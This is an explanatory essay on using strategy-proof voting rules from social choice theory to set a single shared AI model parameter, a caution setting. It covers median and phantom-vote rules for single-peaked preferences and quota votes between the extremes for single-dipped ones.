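# Setting one shared AI model parameter by strategy-proof vote when some stakeholders want a middle value and others prefer the extremes

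## The decision and the terms it needs

When many people share one AI model, its developer has to set some behaviours, such as how readily the model refuses a doubtful request, once for all of them. The developer can decide alone, or can ask the people affected and combine their answers by a voting procedure. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has examined such procedures since the 1950s. Much of this work deals with the worry that people who understand the procedure may misstate their wishes to pull the result their way. A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by doing so.

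One example of such a parameter is a *caution setting*, a single number from 0 to 100 that applies to every user of a model. At 0 the model answers almost everything, and at 100 it refuses anything doubtful. Even at 0 it refuses some requests, because a developer would hardly put every refusal to a vote. Anthropic, for example, places hard constraints on its Claude models, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, and otherwise wants them to weigh the values at stake. A single number is cruder than that, but it is about the simplest thing a model's stakeholders can disagree on.

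The stakeholders include ordinary users, businesses that build products on the model, child-safety groups, researchers, and people harmed by misuse of the model. Some of them want less caution. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers work under no such limits. A child-safety group may well want more caution, even if none of its members ever uses the model. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses the term "nosy" for preferences about what other people receive, such as not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. Despite the disapproving name, such preferences are a large part of why people care about a shared setting.

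### Why theorists treat alignment as social choice

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for applying voting theory to this process in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which draws on a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They ask which people judge the outputs, what criteria those people use, and how the developer combines their judgements. Stakeholders are likely to give conflicting input, and the developer must produce one model, so the developer uses some procedure for combining the input even if nobody deliberately chose it. They expect that choosing the procedure deliberately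 would make the system fairer and more widely accepted.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how social choice can enter during training. If annotators all share one underlying view and sometimes make mistakes, fitting a reward model (the component that scores answers) is ordinary statistical estimation. If they really disagree, the same computation aggregates their preferences and settles trade-offs between their values without showing anyone how. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that aligning an algorithm becomes a social choice problem once its decisions affect more than one person. A shared caution setting meets that condition by definition.

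Some researchers question whether there are preferences to aggregate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size in the caution setting would be noticeable. This objection doesn't count against voting theory itself, but it limits what the theory can do for a developer, because a good procedure can remove a stakeholder's reason to misreport a preference but can't give them a preference they don't have.

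### Two shapes of preference

A stakeholder with a *single-peaked preference* has one favourite value, the peak, and likes values less as they move away from it in either direction. A stakeholder with a *single-dipped preference* has one worst value, the dip, and likes values more as they move away from it in either direction. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2023) define both formally in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*. With a peak at *p*, the stakeholder prefers *x* to *y* whenever *p* ≥ *x* > *y* or *p* ≤ *x* < *y*. With a dip at *d*, the stakeholder prefers *y* to *x* whenever *d* ≥ *x* > *y* or *d* ≤ *x* < *y*. Both conditions compare only values on the same side of the peak or dip, so a stakeholder with a single peak at 50 may rank 100 above or below 25.

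The *shape* of a preference is whether it is single-peaked or single-dipped. The table gives invented rankings of five possible settings.

| Stakeholder | Ranking, best to worst | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50, 25, 75, 0, 100 | Single-peaked, peak at 50 |
| Security researcher | 25, 0, 50, 75, 100 | Single-peaked, peak at 25 |
| Child-safety group | 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 | Single-peaked, peak at 100 |
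| Firm A | 0, 100, 75, 25, 50 | Single-dipped, dip at 50 |
| Firm B | 100, 75, 50, 0, 25 | Single-dipped, dip at 25 |

The child-safety group's preferences are single-peaked, though people misread them because the peak, 100, is at the end of the scale. The group likes each value less the further it is from 100, so 0 is its worst outcome. Firm A, by contrast, prefers either extreme to anything in between, so its preferences are not single-peaked.

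Read literally, the definition of single-dipped also fits the child-safety group, with a dip at 0. The group still belongs with the single-peaked stakeholders because of the other preferences it might have had. In the model of Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, knowing a stakeholder's shape means knowing which rankings that stakeholder could hold. If the child-safety group turned out not to want 100, it would presumably want something like 90, not 0, and would like settings less the further they were from 90 in either direction.

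The usual examples of preferences like Firm A's come from geography. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, mention a landfill, a prison and a transmitter, which each resident wants as far as possible from one particular spot. A caution setting needs a different motive, such as this hypothetical one. Firm A can build on a fully open model and add its own filters, or deploy a fully locked one and hire staff to handle the legitimate requests that the model refuses. In between, it pays for both. Suppose that at settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 the filters cost 10, 9, 8, 4 and 0, and handling refusals costs 0, 6, 9, 10 and 11. The totals are 10, 15, 17, 14 and 11. The firm's costs are lowest at the two ends and highest at 50, which gives the ranking in the table.

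"Prefers either end to the middle" is only a rough description of single-dipped preferences, since Firm B ranks 50 above 0. But every single-dipped stakeholder's favourite is one of the two ends, as Basu Mallik and colleagues prove in a couple of lines. If a value between the ends is the dip itself, both ends are better. Otherwise, the end on the same side of the dip is further from the dip and therefore better.

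### Rules, and the temptation to misreport

A *rule* is a fixed procedure that turns the stakeholders' reports into one value of the setting. Its *range* is the set of values it can produce, which may be smaller than the whole scale. If the developer takes a majority vote between 30 and 70, the range contains only those two values, even if some stakeholders prefer others.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no stakeholder can ever get a result they like better by misreporting. Plenty of sensible-looking rules fail this test, and averaging is one of them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10, which carries over to the caution setting if one multiplies by ten. Three stakeholders have favourites of 30, 60 and 60, and each wants the result as close to their own favourite as possible. Honest reports average to 50. If the first stakeholder reports 0 instead of 30, the average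 falls to 40, and the exaggeration has paid off. (The median, the middle report, would have stayed at 60 in both cases.)

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt an idea from Barberà and Peleg's 1990 work, in which each person has a menu of the results they can bring about, given everyone else's reports. A rule is strategy-proof when an honest report always gets each person the best item on their menu. If two others report 60, averaging gives the first stakeholder a menu from about 40 to 73. The closest available result to the 30 they want is 40, but an honest report results in 50, so averaging is not strategy-proof.

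Counting first choices can also reward a dishonest vote. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes a small election that applies directly here. Three stakeholders each vote for 0, 50 or 100, the value with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lowest number. One votes for 0 and another for 50. The third is the child-safety group, which ranks 100 first, then 50, then 0. If it votes honestly, the three-way tie sets the parameter to 0, the group's worst outcome, so it does better by voting for 50, which then wins.

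Conitzer and Walsh list several drawbacks of strategic voting, which apply even when it only leads the group to a compromise. The developer never learns the true level of support for 100, which matters the next time the question comes up. Stakeholders who know less about the others vote less effectively, so a large customer with analysts on staff would have an edge over a parent. Everyone also spends effort guessing how the others will vote. Keeping the rule secret is a poor defence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", and Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on people's ignorance to computer security through obscurity.

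A developer would want to avoid a *dictatorial* rule, which always chooses one fixed stakeholder's favourite among the possible outcomes. Such a rule is strategy-proof in a useless way, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the outcome. A developer would also want the rule to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that it never chooses a value if there is another feasible value that every stakeholder prefers. This is a weak requirement that doesn't ensure fairness, since even a dictatorial rule meets it if the dictator can choose any value on the scale.

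### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if stakeholders may rank the values in any way and the rule does not use chance, every strategy-proof rule that can select more than two values is dictatorial.

A case with two stakeholders and three values shows how the problem arises. Suppose a strategy-proof rule can choose 0, 50 or 100, and that when Firm A reports 0 as its favourite, the child-safety group's menu contains 0 and 50 but not 100. (The full proof shows that the menu can depend only on the firm's favourite.) The group ranks 100 first and 50 second, so it gets 50. This is the worst result for Firm A, which ranks the values 0, 100, 50. The firm can get 100 instead by falsely reporting it as its favourite, because a strategy-proof rule that can choose 100 must do so when everyone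 ranks it first. The firm gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategy-proof.

A similar argument excludes a menu with 0 and 100 but not 50. The group's menu must therefore contain either only 0, in which case the firm gets its choice, or all three values, in which case the group does. The full proof shows that whichever of them gets its choice here also gets it in every other case.

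Changing the ballot format would not help, because Gibbard derived his result from a more general theorem about games in which players can have any set of actions, not just rankings to submit. The theorem therefore also covers sliders, points and star ratings. Lotteries help only a little. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) found that the strategy-proof rules that use chance are random mixtures of rules in which at most one person's vote affects the outcome and rules that confine the outcome to two fixed values. For example, a developer could pick one stakeholder at random and do what that person wants, but few people would consider that consultation.

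The theorem has two conditions that a developer can try to drop, and Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues name both. One is the number of values the rule can choose. If it can only choose 0 or 100, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because a stakeholder can never gain by voting for the option they like less. But the rule is then not Pareto efficient, because it could not choose 50 even if every stakeholder preferred 50 to both options.

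The other condition is that stakeholders may hold any ranking. The argument above relied on a firm that ranks the values 0, 100, 50. If every stakeholder is single-peaked, no such firm exists, and non-dictatorial rules such as the median become strategy-proof. This restriction is severe. Of the 120 ways to rank five settings, 16 are single-peaked and 16 are single-dipped. The two rankings that run straight up or straight down the scale are both, so the two shapes together cover 30 of the 120. A developer can't impose the restriction by discarding ballots that don't fit, because, as Conitzer and Walsh observe, that only forces people to misreport. The developer therefore has to find out whether stakeholders' preferences have these shapes before choosing a rule.

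## When every stakeholder has one favourite value

Suppose the developer finds that every stakeholder's preferences are single-peaked. Five stakeholders have peaks at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90, and the developer asks each for a favourite value of the caution setting. Averaging the answers rewards exaggeration here too. Honest answers average 51, but the stakeholder who wants 60 can raise the average to 59 by reporting 100. The median is 50 in both cases.

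Averaging also gives the developer misleading information about what stakeholders want. Once the others realise that exaggerating helps them, the stakeholders who want 20 and 35 report 0, and the one who wants 90 reports 100. The reports settle at 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, where the average is 50 and no stakeholder can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. The lying hardly changes the setting, because the honest average is almost the same. But a developer who took the reports at face value would think that two stakeholders wanted 0 and two wanted 100, when only one of the five wants a setting above 60.

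### Why nobody gains against the median

The stakeholder with a peak at 60 cannot move the median of 50 any closer to 60. Any report of 50 or more leaves the median where it is, and a report below 50 moves it further away. The same reasoning applies in the opposite direction to stakeholders with peaks below 50, and the stakeholder at 50 already has the best possible result.

The argument doesn't depend on how a stakeholder ranks values on opposite sides of their peak, such as whether the stakeholder at 60 prefers 40 or 85. That stakeholder can only choose between 50 and lower values, and everyone with a single peak at 60 ranks those values in the same order. So the developer only needs to ask each stakeholder for their favourite value, not a full ranking.

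Groups can't gain by misreporting together either. To raise the result above 50, someone whose honest report was 50 or less would have to report a higher number, and would end up further from their own peak. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, notes that the main theorems about such rules still hold under the stronger requirement that no group can misreport together and leave every member better off. That matters for a caution setting because trade associations and campaign groups can easily tell their members what to report.

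Majority voting also favours the median. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of single-peaked voters, the median peak beats every other value in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, 50 beats 60 because the stakeholders at 20, 35 and 50 prefer it, and it beats 40 because those at 50, 60 and 90 do. A value that wins all its head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues also credit Black with observing that the median is strategy-proof.

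With an even number of stakeholders, there can be two middle favourite values. Black let one of the voters break the tie. A developer could instead add a fixed vote at 100, which makes the total odd and always selects the higher of the two.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

That fixed vote is the key to all the other strategy-proof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that every strategy-proof rule that treats all stakeholders alike is a median of their peaks and some fixed votes. Kim Border and James Jordan later described these as the votes of "phantom" voters, and the name stuck. For *n* stakeholders with peaks *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the rule has the form

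*result* = median(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ₊₁)

where the designer chooses the *n* + 1 phantom votes *b*. If the rule must also be Pareto efficient, there are only *n* − 1 of them. Moulin assumed that the rule uses nothing but the reported peaks. Weymark proves that for a strategy-proof rule this is equivalent to assuming that the range has no gaps.

All these rules are strategy-proof, because phantom votes are fixed and the argument about the median still applies. Surprisingly, no other rules are. Weymark's proof starts with a single stakeholder. If the rule can produce any value from 30 to 70, for example, a strategy-proof rule must choose the value in this band closest to the stakeholder's peak, which is the median of 30, 70 and the peak. The proof then adds stakeholders one at a time. Each new stakeholder also faces a band of possible results, with ends that depend on the others' reports.

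The *n* + 1 phantom votes are the settings the developer chooses for cases where every stakeholder wants either 0 or 100. With five stakeholders, the developer has to decide what the setting should be if none of them wants 100, if one does, and so on up to all five. These six settings can't fall as the number who want 100 rises, and they determine the result for every other set of peaks. Efficiency requires that a unanimous group get what it wants, so the first phantom must be at 0 and the last at 100. Those two cancel out, leaving four.

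The table shows what some choices of four phantoms do with the original peaks of 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90.

| Phantom votes | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | Picks the lowest peak |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 | Picks the median peak |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | Picks the second-highest peak |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | Picks the highest peak |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | Stays at 70 unless all peaks lie on one side of it |
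| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | Moves up by a fifth of the scale for each stakeholder who switches from 0 to 100 |

A developer can therefore openly favour caution when placing the phantoms. With two phantoms at 0 and two at 100, the result is 50. With one at 0 and three at 100, it is 60, and still nobody gains by lying. A cruder method is to add 10 to the median as a safety margin. This also gives 60 if everyone is honest, but the stakeholder who wants 50 can report 40, which lowers the median to 40 and the final setting to 50.

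The lean depends on the proportion of phantoms at each end, so a few extra votes would make little difference in a large consultation. With 1,001 stakeholders there are 1,000 phantoms. If 250 of them are at 0 and 750 at 100, the result is the 751st-lowest peak, and about a quarter of the stakeholders are enough to keep the setting high. The developer could then state in a policy document that the setting is high enough for three quarters of the people it asked. The developer has to fix the phantoms before it sees any reports. If it chose them afterwards, they would depend on what people had said, and stakeholders would again have a reason to misreport.

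Using all six phantoms makes sense when the developer wants hard limits. With three at 20 and three at 80, the rule selects the median peak if it lies between 20 and 80, and otherwise the nearer limit. It isn't Pareto efficient on the full scale, because five stakeholders who all wanted 10 would get 20. A developer with a legal duty to refuse certain requests may want the limit to hold even then.

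In the last row of the table, evenly spread phantoms give 50, which is also where the average ended up once everybody exaggerated. The two results agree for any set of single peaks, so a developer who likes what averaging does in practice can get the same result from honest reports by using these phantoms.

### What a lean costs, and what the median ignores

Setting caution at 60 would overrule a majority, since three of the five stakeholders prefer 50. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) use this kind of defeat to argue for the plain median without considering lies. A developer who asks only for peaks doesn't know the rest of anyone's ranking, so they require that no unchosen value could beat a chosen one in a majority vote, whatever those rankings are. They also require that changes in the most extreme peaks not affect the result, much as a few outliers don't move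 a robust statistical estimate. For an odd number of stakeholders, the median is the only Pareto efficient rule that meets both requirements.

Whether it is good to ignore extreme peaks depends on who holds them. Suppose 60 stakeholders want a setting of 30 and 40 want 90. The median is 30, the same as if the 40 had not voted. Evenly spread phantoms would give 40, a small concession, and the average would be 54 if everyone reported honestly. If misuse of the model has harmed those 40 people, many would think 30 unfair, and theorems about strategy-proofness do not address that complaint. Moulin wrote that with single-peaked preferences "it makes little sense to object against the Condorcet procedure" or one of his variants of it. That is persuasive as a response to worries about manipulation, but much less so when the concern is how strongly people feel.

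One option is to give some stakeholders' votes more weight. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) doubt that equal treatment is always appropriate, because an AI system may affect some people far more than others. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights, so that the developer doesn't set them alone.

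Strategy-proofness can accommodate this. Moulin described the rules for unequal stakeholders too, and they assign a number *a* to every possible group *S* of stakeholders, including the empty one:

*result* = the minimum over all groups *S* of max(*a*ₛ, the highest peak in *S*)

Each group can guarantee that the setting goes no higher than its members' highest peak or the number the designer assigns it, whichever is larger. The chosen setting is the lowest of these limits. Five stakeholders form 32 groups, counting the empty group, so the designer has 32 numbers to choose.

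Most useful rules need only a few different numbers. Say the stakeholder at 90 is the child-safety group. The developer assigns 0 to every set of three or more stakeholders that includes the child-safety group, 55 to every set of three or more that doesn't, and 100 to all smaller sets. The stakeholders at 20, 35 and 50 would have won under the plain median, but under this rule they can only bring the setting down to 55. To go lower, they would need the child-safety group to report a peak below 55. That group can therefore veto settings below 55 without being a dictator, and no stakeholder has a reason to lie about its peak.

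A simpler version of the same idea is to give some stakeholders several votes each. In 1954, the Iranian Oil Consortium adopted a weighted rule to set its total annual output. Each member company voted for a level, and the consortium chose the highest level that companies holding at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes.

Barberà and Jackson (1991), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, a working paper published in 1994, dropped Moulin's extra assumptions and described the complete class of strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences. What they added concerns ranges with gaps. If the developer excludes everything between 40 and 60, a stakeholder with a peak at 50 may like 40 and 60 equally, and the rule needs a strategy-proof way to break the tie. (Once some stakeholders are single-dipped, designers can place phantom votes on pairs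 of values as well as on single ones.)

### Proposals to set AI thresholds by vote

Bachmann and colleagues match each stage of developing a machine learning system to a known voting problem. The first stage is deciding whether to allow a particular use at all. Stakeholders might accept software that filters job applications, for instance, only if tests show that its bias is low enough. They therefore have to agree on which measures to use and what thresholds the system must meet before deployment. For numerical thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures "to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting". They treat the choice of measures as a separate problem, electing a committee of fixed size, and know of no work on choosing measures and thresholds together.

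The one-line recommendation depends on stakeholders having single-peaked preferences. For a limit on bias, this is often plausible. Somebody whose favourite limit is 5% probably finds 3% needlessly strict and 10% too lax. An opponent who wants a limit so strict that no system could pass also has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at the strict end of the scale. But a campaigner might like a strict limit best and still prefer no official limit to a weak one that makes a bad system look respectable. Under the median rule, such a person can gain by misreporting their preferences.

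The British project "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems" addresses the broader problem of combining people's views about acceptable risk. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, supports it. One result is a paper on which options a society should consent to, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026). Each person rates all the options and marks those they find acceptable. The procedure then returns a set of permitted options, which may include all of them or none, and leaves the final choice to a later step.

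The paper gives three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. Its main proposal, the approval-weighted veto core, covers the first two. A group can block an option that none of its members accept if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. That share must exceed 1 minus the ratio of the group's size to the number of people who accept the option. If 90 people accept a setting and 10 object, the objectors must all prefer more than about 89% of the scale to it. If 60 accept and 40 object, the threshold falls to a third, and objectors who outnumber the supporters can always block.

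This changes the outcome for the 60 stakeholders who want 30 and the 40 who want 90. If the 40 find 30 unacceptable, they can block it, because they all prefer everything between 30 and 90 to it, and that range is well over a third of the scale. They couldn't block a compromise they had marked as acceptable. But if the 60 reject everything above 50 and the 40 reject everything below 60, no compromise exists and the procedure excludes every setting. A developer that has to pick a number would have no setting to choose, although it might reasonably conclude that one shared setting doesn't suit these people.

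Dong and colleagues tested several procedures on five datasets. In one dataset, annotators had ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. One procedure permitted every answer that at least half of the annotators accepted. For 50 prompts, this included an answer that a minority should have been able to block under a standard of veto power proportional to group size. For 52 prompts, a procedure based only on that standard permitted an answer that fewer than half accepted. The approval-weighted version avoided both errors on every dataset. However, it often permitted disputed answers when there was one that everybody accepted, which Dong and colleagues correct by adding a step that compares options in pairs.

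These fairness results are useful for protecting minorities, but they don't replace the median rules, which remove the reason to lie. The paper assumes that people tell the truth and leaves incentives to future work. Lying might help a stakeholder who wants 60 but could live with 30. Only people who reject a setting can help to block it, so that stakeholder has a reason to call 30 unacceptable. The paper's real-world datasets also involve answers, election candidates, kidney patients and driving policies, not a single number on a scale.

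### Reporting a range instead of a number

Some stakeholders may find it easier to say which settings they could accept than to name a favourite. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies rules that combine each person's acceptable range into a common one. He focuses mainly on legal standards, such as what a community regards as defamatory, but also mentions developers who want to know whether a language model's answers lean further to the left or right than people find acceptable.

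Miller's *endpoint rules* choose the lower and upper limits separately, so the permitted range has no gaps. Suppose three stakeholders accept settings of 10 to 60, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. The median version takes the middle lower limit and the middle upper limit, which gives 20 to 50. Other versions permit narrower or wider ranges, and the widest runs from the lowest limit anyone names to the highest. Permitting every setting that a majority accepts doesn't work, because it can leave a gap. In this example, two stakeholders accept 25 and two accept 45, but only one accepts 35.

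Miller proves a close counterpart of Moulin's theorem for ranges. The strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike are the medians of the *n* reported ranges and *n* + 1 phantom ranges. If the developer also wants the result to shift by 10 whenever all the reports shift by 10, only the endpoint rules remain. Averaging the limits of the ranges is not strategy-proof, just as averaging single numbers is not.

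The theorem assumes that stakeholders have single-peaked preferences about ranges. Each has a favourite range and likes any other range better as its limits move towards those of the favourite. This assumption fits a product that lets users choose their own settings within common bounds, but it fits badly if the developer plans to pick one number from the winning range. In that case, the developer should ask each stakeholder for a single number, because a stakeholder can gain by misreporting a range. Suppose three stakeholders have acceptable ranges of 20 to 40, 30 to 60 and 10 to 50. The median rule gives 20 to 50, and the developer sets caution at the midpoint, 35. The first stakeholder's favourite value is 30. By reporting 10 to 40 instead of 20 to 40, this stakeholder changes the result to 10 to 50, which has a midpoint of 30.

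Ranges also leave less room to favour high or low values deliberately. In *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, Yu (2026) proves that with an odd number of stakeholders, the plain median is the only rule that is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient and treats everyone alike. With an even number, no rule meets all three conditions.

In an example adapted from Yu's proof, five stakeholders vote under the earlier rule that leaned towards caution, which now takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-highest upper limit. Three want the range to contain only 50, and two want it to run from 0 to 100. The result is 50 to 100, but all five may prefer 0 to 50. The first three would if they object more to an upper limit that is too high than to a lower limit that is too low, and the other two would if they care more about permitting low settings than high ones.

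Groups can manipulate the median of ranges, but not the median of single numbers. Suppose three stakeholders want 10 to 60, 20 to 70 and 30 to 90. If they report honestly, the result is 20 to 70. But the first cares mostly about the lower limit and the third about the upper. If both report 10 to 90, the result becomes 10 to 90. Each gets the limit they care about most, while the other limit moves further from what they want. Yu finds that only two kinds of rule based on reported ranges are immune to such deals: those that respond to a single stakeholder, and those that fix one of the limits in advance. A developer worried about these deals could set the upper limit itself and have stakeholders vote only on the lower one.

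## When every stakeholder prefers either end to the middle

Suppose all five stakeholders are firms with single-dipped preferences, with dips at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90. The median dip, 50, is a poor choice because it is one firm's worst value and close to the worst for two others. The developer might hope that another formula would turn the five dips into a sensible setting.

If stakeholders may hold any single-dipped preference, a strategy-proof rule, which never rewards lying, can have at most two possible outcomes, whether the scale has five settings or infinitely many. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues credit this result to Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2012) and Manjunath (2014), and Basu Mallik and colleagues also cite earlier work by Peremans and Storcken (1999).

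### Why a third value gives somebody a reason to lie

An example with two firms and three values shows the problem. Firm C likes 0 best and Firm D likes 100 best. Suppose a strategy-proof rule can choose 0, 50 or 100. No single-dipped firm ranks 50 first, so the rule can only choose it as a compromise between firms that want opposite ends. Suppose also that the rule chooses 50 when Firm C's worst value is 100 and Firm D's is 0, so that both rank 50 second. The table shows what the rule must then do in other cases.

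| | Firm D's worst value is 0 | Firm D's worst value is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm C's worst value is 100** | 50 | 0 |
| **Firm C's worst value is 50** | 100 | ? |

In the bottom left cell, Firm C ranks the values 0, 100, 50. It can get 100 by reporting 100 as its favourite, because both firms then rank 100 first. It can't get 0, or it would have done so in the top left cell too. The best value it can get is therefore 100, so a strategy-proof rule must choose 100. The same reasoning with the firms swapped puts 0 in the top right cell.

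No value works in the last cell, where both firms like 50 least. If the rule chooses 0, Firm D can falsely claim that 0 is its worst value, which moves the result to 100. If the rule chooses 100, Firm C can falsely claim that 100 is its worst value, which moves the result to 0. If the rule chooses 50, either firm can gain by making its false claim. The situation resembles a game of chicken. A firm that admits it likes the middle least has to accept the other firm's preferred end to avoid the middle, so both firms pretend the middle is acceptable to them.

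With more stakeholders, two blocs can replace the two firms. The argument still works because, as Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2012) point out in *On the location of public bads*, no group with identical preferences can gain by misreporting together if no individual can gain by misreporting. The published proofs also cover rules with more than three possible outcomes.

The argument requires that either firm might like the middle least. Suppose the developer knew that Firm C would never rank the values in the order 0, 100, 50. It could then choose 100 whenever Firm C ranks 100 first. Otherwise, it would choose 50 if Firm D ranks the values in the order 100, 50, 0, and would choose 0 if Firm D does not. This rule can select any of the three values, and neither firm can gain by lying. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues give a similar example with one stakeholder of each preference shape, in which excluding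 a single ranking makes a new rule possible.

Peremans and Storcken found that a strategy-proof rule for *n* stakeholders has at most 2ⁿ possible outcomes, or 32 for five stakeholders, whichever single-dipped rankings the developer can rule out. For example, if every firm wanted the setting either as low or as high as possible, the developer could raise it by 20 for each firm that wanted it high. But those two rankings are also single-peaked, so if stakeholders held no others, none of them would prefer both extremes to the middle.

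### Why dips leave fewer rules than peaks

Each single-dipped ranking is a single-peaked ranking in reverse, so knowing that a stakeholder's preferences are single-dipped rules out as many rankings as knowing that they are single-peaked. Predictability therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two shapes.

The information is less useful when stakeholders are single-dipped. When single-peaked stakeholders can pick any value from 30 to 70, every value in the band could be somebody's choice. A single-dipped stakeholder offered the same band takes either 30 or 70. If their dip is at 50, the choice depends on how they rank values on opposite sides of the dip, which single-dipped preferences don't restrict. In the last cell of the table, Firm C and Firm D both had dips at 50 but wanted opposite ends.

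Putting the options on a line therefore helps much less when preferences are single-dipped. With five single-peaked stakeholders, the developer can place four phantom votes anywhere on the scale and get an efficient rule that treats everyone alike, but with five single-dipped stakeholders it has only five such rules to choose from. The choice is usually even more limited in two dimensions, where Öztürk and colleagues find that for most polygons only dictatorial rules are both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

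### Voting with a quota

Those five rules are votes between 0 and 100 with different quotas. A quota is the number of votes one option needs to win; otherwise, the other option wins. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) restates a result from Moulin (1983) that every strategy-proof rule that chooses between two values and treats all stakeholders alike is a vote of this kind. If the rule treats everyone alike, only the number of votes can matter. An extra vote for 0 must never change the result from 0 to 100, or someone who wanted 0 would do better by voting for 100. The result must therefore switch to 0 at some number of votes for 0 and stay there as that number rises.

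Suppose the firms with dips at 20 and 35 prefer 100, and those with dips at 50, 60 and 90 prefer 0. The developer should ask each firm which end it prefers rather than where its dip is, because a firm with a dip at 35 might still prefer 0. Under a simple majority, 0 wins by three votes to two. If the developer requires four votes for 0, the permissive end, caution is set at 100 with the same votes. The three firms that want 0 can't produce a fourth vote by lying, alone or together, and the other two already have what they want.

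The quota is the only way to favour caution in such a vote. A quota of five lets any one firm block the permissive setting, while a quota of one lets any one firm impose it. A quota of four out of five corresponds to placing one phantom at 0 and three at 100 in a single-peaked group. A developer that doesn't want to treat all firms alike can instead list the groups whose votes are enough for 0, as long as adding members to a winning group never makes it lose.

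### Why the two values have to be the ends

Under the conditions so far, the developer could hold the vote between 30 and 70, but the result could be inefficient. If all five firms had dips at 100, they would all vote for 30, even though they would all prefer 0. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues use this kind of case to show that an efficient rule must be able to choose both ends of the scale. Since a strategy-proof rule for single-dipped stakeholders can choose only two values, one that is also efficient can choose only the two ends.

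With a quota between one and five, a vote between the ends is always efficient, because the winning end is at least one firm's favourite. Single-dipped stakeholders can't all prefer 50 to both ends, so the earlier objection to such a vote doesn't apply. If they all prefer 70 to 50, their dips must all be below 70, so they like 100 even better.

A middle value can still be efficient. When Firm C ranks the values 0, 50, 100 and Firm D ranks them 100, 50, 0, no other value is better than 50 for both firms. Basu Mallik and colleagues give a similar example to show that efficiency alone doesn't exclude the middle. The developer has to give up this compromise because offering it would reward lying in other cases.

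### When losing the vote is better than a compromise

A developer who sets a shared parameter to 50 to be fair to both sides can leave every firm worse off than losing a yes-or-no vote between the extremes would. Suppose three of five firms have Firm A's invented costs, which were 10 at 0, 17 at 50 and 11 at 100, and the other two have the same costs in reverse order, with 11 at 0 and 10 at 100. A majority vote chooses 0, so the two losing firms have a cost of 11 instead of 10. At 50, all five would have a cost of 17.

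The case for the vote is weaker if some dips lie near the ends. Suppose 100 firms vote between 0 and 100, and a setting's benefit to each firm equals its distance from that firm's dip. If 51 firms have dips at 49 and the other 49 have dips at 100, the first group slightly prefers 100 and wins the vote. The other 49 firms get the setting they like least, so the total benefit of 2,601 goes entirely to the majority. At 0 the total would have been 7,399, and the 51 firms would have been only slightly worse off.

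This loss arises because votes don't record how much each firm cares. Restricting the choice to two values doesn't cause it, since one of the two ends always gives the largest total distance, as *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) notes. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, prove that a majority vote between the ends always achieves at least a third of the best possible total, and that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more without using chance.

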